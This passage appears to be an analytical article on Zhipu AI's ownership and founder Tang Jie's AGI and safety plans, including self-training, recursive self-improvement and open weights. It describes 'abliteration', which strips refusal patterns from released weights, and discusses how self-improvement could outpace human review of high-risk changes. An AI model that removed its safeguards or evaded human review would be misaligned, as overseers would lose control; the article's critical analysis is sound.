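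The share sales have also taken the founders' group below a legal threshold. Hong Kong's listing rules normally count a group as controlling if it has at least 30% of the votes or can choose most of the board. Zhipu AI had 440,230,190 shares in issue at the end of January, according to its monthly return, which put the group at 30.22%. By July the total had risen by 5,612,900, exactly the number of extra shares the underwriters had an option to take. That increase alone reduced the group's stake to 29.84%, and the placing reduced it to 28.57%.

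Unless the group has bought shares since, it now counts as a controlling shareholder only if it can choose most of the board. The change barely affects its power at shareholders' meetings, since the other holdings are small and scattered. But it makes control harder to rebuild, because under Hong Kong's takeover code a group that climbs back to 30% by buying shares must normally offer to buy out everyone else.

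Zhipu also plans to list in Shanghai. In April 2025, before it turned to Hong Kong, it began the tutoring that Chinese regulators require for a mainland listing, Yicai Global reported. A mainland prospectus must identify the company's "actual controller", the person or people who can in fact direct it. Zhipu could name Liu alone, because of his votes, or Liu and Tang together, because of their agreement and the contracts that investors had both men sign.

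If Zhipu chooses the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, it must also name its core technical staff, describe their work and pay, and report any departures. Omitting Tang would be hard to reconcile with his public role, but naming him would require Zhipu to disclose much of what the Hong Kong rules let him keep private. Either way, Zhipu would have to define his position more clearly in a Shanghai prospectus than it did in the Hong Kong one.

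## Tang's views on AGI and its risks, 2023 to 2026

Tang expects AI to become far more capable than people, and he wants Zhipu to help bring that about. He also thinks research on controlling such systems has to keep pace with research on building them. He has paired the two since at least May 2024, when he lectured at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One of his last slides was labeled "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment". Superalignment is research on keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. His 2023 talk dealt with more practical weaknesses of language models.

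### From chatbots to consciousness

In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, the slides for the 2024 lecture, Tang drew four steps toward AGI. The first is a chatbot that handles only text, and the second also handles images and other kinds of input. The third is a virtual assistant that works a phone or computer through its screen, for example by changing the display settings. The fourth is an assistant in the physical world, such as a robot. Along the way, the system goes from waiting for requests to acting on its own initiative. After the fourth step, Tang wrote "AGI" with a question mark.

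The same lecture covered research by Tang and three colleagues on why new abilities seem to appear suddenly. On four tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, models of three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. After that they improved steadily. The group summarised the pattern as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold for a particular ability, and 0 means performance no better than guessing. Loss falls predictably as models grow, so the formula also gives the smallest model that should have the ability. This could help a developer foresee a dangerous ability, but only if its threshold is already known from earlier models that had it.

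In the January 2026 talk that ChinaTalk translated, Tang named three things people do much better than models: combining the senses, remembering and continuing to learn, and reflecting on themselves. He also described "five layers of thinking", the last two of which are self-awareness and consciousness. He used "self-awareness" to mean that a model could explain why it produced something, what it is and what its goals are. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that large models could reach that point, and said only that AI might be conscious one day. Zhipu's prospectus also lists five stages, ending with self-perception and consciousness, but the wording may not be Tang's.

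The steps of 2024 are easier to check than consciousness, which has no agreed test. Anyone can see whether an assistant can operate a phone. Self-awareness in Tang's sense is also hard to test, because a model can describe its goals fluently in a way that has little to do with the computation behind its answers.

In January, Tang's idea of superintelligence was still modest. He thought computers might exceed human abilities "in certain areas" by combining larger storage, more complicated logic and faster search.

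### Relativity as the test for AGI

Tang set a much higher bar for AGI in the July letter to staff that 36氪 printed. He defined it as the sum of all human intelligence, not the intelligence of one genius. He wrote that the only measure of AGI is whether AI can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

The definition and the test don't quite match. Relativity was largely the work of one person, so a machine could produce something comparable and still fall well short of humanity as a whole. The test would also be slow to apply, since scientists can take years to confirm a new theory and agree on its importance.

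Tang's colleagues have used lower standards for AGI. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, chief executive Zhang Peng discussed the common view that AI counts as AGI once it matches average human performance across a wide range of abilities. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, followed OpenAI's five levels, which run from basic dialogue to collective intelligence, according to TechNode (2025). Zhipu could therefore meet its chief executive's standard for AGI long before it met Tang's.

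A system could do great harm without passing Tang's test for AGI. His own example of a long task is a model that continuously searches software for security holes. Such a model could be dangerous without discovering any new physics, so safeguards introduced only after AGI in his sense would come too late.

Tang also looks beyond AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the letter he cited a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, which argues that superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever surpassed a person. If the number of AGI copies running worldwide grew tenfold a year, there would be 100 million after five years, which implies a starting point of 1,000. The copies would think a hundred times as efficiently and effortlessly share what they learned, so as a group they would amount to ASI. Tang concluded that reaching ASI takes both better algorithms and enormous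 computing power.

He repeated the aim in September, when he told students in his first machine learning class of the term that AGI and ASI were the next main goals, according to 华尔街见闻's *挤爆了！智谱创始人唐杰清华开课首日座无虚席*. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that most Chinese developers have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet ASI. If that is right, Tang is something of an exception.

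### The four aims of the July letter

Tang's strategy, which he called the "Touch High" plan, was for Zhipu to put AGI research ahead of quick commercial returns for two years.

The first is long tasks, which may take weeks, months or years. Zhipu would develop a new kind of memory so that a model could learn as it worked, and could break a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of smaller tasks. The second is a society of thousands of autonomous agents with different skills and "personalities" that debate, review one another's code and allocate resources. Tang had earlier talked of companies with one human employee, but he now expected fully automated ones.

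The third is self-training, which Tang called the hardest and most tempting. Models would write code, clean and generate data, and train themselves. He argued that good human data was running out, and that models could create new knowledge by competing with one another, as game-playing programs have done. The system could also rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The purpose was to keep the physical limits of human engineers from slowing progress.

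The fourth is "extreme safety governance", which Tang said he most wanted to stress. He pointed out that a leading foreign company had held back the full release of its best model because of the risks, and argued that work on superintelligence and superalignment must advance together. He sees safety as a condition for society to allow such a powerful technology.

Tang named misuse as a danger but did not describe how an AI system might escape human control. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned more bluntly that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Neither Tang nor the journal called for a slowdown, and Tang considers the trend irreversible.

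### Values and interpretability

Tang rejected safety measures added from outside, such as filters that check a model's answers. He wanted Zhipu to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms. He was probably using the term loosely, to mean that training should give the model its values. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation.

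Developers usually write down principles, have people or another model grade a language model's answers against them, and train the model to earn better grades, since it has no list of axioms they can edit. The trained model tends strongly to follow the principles, but an unusual request or further training can still overcome that tendency. Someone also has to decide what happens when the principles conflict. Tang wrote that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy, and he gave no order of priority between ethics and law.

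Researchers could use his other proposal, mechanistic interpretability, to check whether the training had worked. They record the activity inside a model and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step in its reasoning. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the method became reliable enough, it could reveal when a model gave an acceptable answer for an unacceptable reason, which is hard to detect from answers alone.

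Interpretability fits Tang's second aim less well. In a society of thousands of agents, harm could come from their interactions, even if each agent's steps all looked harmless. Researchers would have to study the whole group as well as the neural network inside each agent. The same applies to a superintelligence made of 100 million copies.

Tang pledged 百亿级资源 (literally "resources on the scale of ten billion") to interpretability, but named no currency. If he meant yuan, the pledge would be at least 10 billion, or 5 billion a year over the two years of the plan. Zhipu's total research and development spending was 2.2 billion yuan in 2024 and about 1.6 billion in the first half of 2025.

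Zhipu can probably afford this after its share sale in July. But it would be an unusually large sum for one branch of safety research, and "resources" could include computing power that Zhipu would have bought anyway. Unless the company specifies the currency and what counts toward the total, outsiders could hardly tell whether it had kept the promise.

### Self-training and the safeguards

In September Tang said that Zhipu already had the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to improve AI, but that the full version was still far off. Zhipu had to run GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, with immature software and patchy documentation. In two weeks it got the model running and roughly tripled its throughput. Agents powered by GLM-5.3 did most of the work, according to 第一财经.

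The agents could write code well enough but often could not tell why something had become slower. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) gives the example of a 20% fall in throughput. The figure alone does not show where the problem is, and a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore gave the agents quick, local checks of whether a calculation was right, where the time went, and which option was faster under which conditions. Using these checks, an agent found why data transfers were holding up other work and cut the overhead from more than 30% to under 1%.

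This made the model cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Still, each task the agents finish can become a training exercise for the next model, so the gains may carry over to it. Tang stressed that people still set the goals, built the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change.

That last safeguard conflicts with the purpose of self-training. If engineers must review every high-risk change, the speed of their reviews limits progress. If Zhipu wants to escape that limit, as Tang wrote in July, it has to review less or hand some of the reviewing to machines. Tang has not explained which changes people would always have to approve.

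Like Zhipu's earlier training on code, the self-training loop depends on easy, objective checks. Many questions in superalignment have no such checks, for example whether a model is being honest about something its supervisors cannot verify. Self-training is therefore likely to speed up capabilities work more than safety work, even if Zhipu gives both the same priority.

In September Zhipu raised another 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it, about 20 billion, to recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网. The pledge for interpretability was less specific. The company plans to train its next generation of models in environments built by the current one. Agents would create the tasks and the programs that check the answers, and models would produce and review much of the data. Rules, test runs and human spot checks would serve as further controls.

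An essay on the business site 虎嗅网 offers a useful comparison. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) sorts self-improving AI into five levels and proposes stricter rules for each:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises toward a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources, outside tests |
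| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence, continuous audit |
| 5 | Runs the full loop | No unsupervised development |

Zhipu's September project was probably at level 2, with some features of level 3, since people set the goal but the agents worked out their own explanations and fixes. The plan for the next models is closer to level 4. The essay also recommends that no single system control every part of the loop. Zhipu's plan would make that recommendation harder to follow, because a flaw in one generation of models could affect both the next generation's training and the checks meant to find it.

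Tang's remarks in the autumn were more cautious than his letter. On 17 October he told a conference that AI could once learn everything from data but now had to learn from people how to solve complex problems (东方财富网, *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习*, 2026). This is compatible with self-training if people supply the methods and models practise them, but it gives people a larger role than "fully self-training" suggests. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by early November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that also created new risks for human oversight.

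### The case for openness

Tang argued in the July letter that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from closed technology and barriers. He also wrote that advanced AI should not belong to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it away at any time. Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

This argument has considerable merit. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that its maker might not have thought of or want to pay for. They can also do the interpretability research that Tang considers so important, which requires access to the model's internals. And a foreign government or supplier cannot cut users off from a copy they already have, which is an obvious attraction for a company on the US Entity List.

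The main objection is that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026), a CBS News glossary, describes "abliteration", which removes a model's safeguards. Safety training leaves patterns in the weights that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. Someone with the weights can find and remove these patterns, so the model no longer refuses such requests.

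Tang's argument is stronger on finding faults than on fixing them. Public scrutiny helps ordinary open-source software because most users want the repair once somebody finds a fault, but a person who wants a model to help with an attack has no reason to install a safer version. Interpretability doesn't solve this and may make it worse, since a better understanding of how a model refuses also shows what to remove. Tang's alternative to outside filters is to build values into the model, but that gives little protection against somebody who can alter the model.

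Tang and Zhipu have not always followed the principle. In the 2024 lecture, Tang presented ChatGLM as a way to open up the secrets of GPT, even though Zhipu kept its large chat models closed. The staged release of GLM-5.4 was another exception. Such caution is sensible, but it helps only if restricting access improves safety, at least for a while.

The Chinese government may also limit how open Zhipu can be. Shortly before Tang's letter, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Once weights are on the internet, people abroad can copy them, so an effective limit would probably have to stop developers from publishing them. Zhipu still planned to publish GLM-5.4's weights in late November, which suggests that no general ban was in force by then. A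 ban would put Tang's principle that AI should serve national strategy in conflict with his principle that it should be open to everyone.

### Zhipu's safety commitments and grades

Zhipu made its most specific safety promise in May 2024, two years before Tang's letter. At the AI summit in Seoul, it was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. If a company could not do so, it was not to develop or release the model. Zhipu had still not published a framework at the end of 2025.

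The company does test its models for safety. The *GLM-4.5* report includes results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as ethics, mental health and bias. The test measures whether a model can recognise a safe answer, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its supervisors, which are closer to the risks superalignment is meant to address.

Zhipu's prospectus cites the company's inclusion in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, as recognition. Its grades were poor: D in December 2024, F in July 2025 and D in December 2025. No company got more than a C+ in any of these editions. The institute cautioned in July 2025 that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less common among Chinese companies, partly because the state already regulates AI there. That is a fair defence of some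 of the low marks, but not of Zhipu's failure to publish the framework it had promised.
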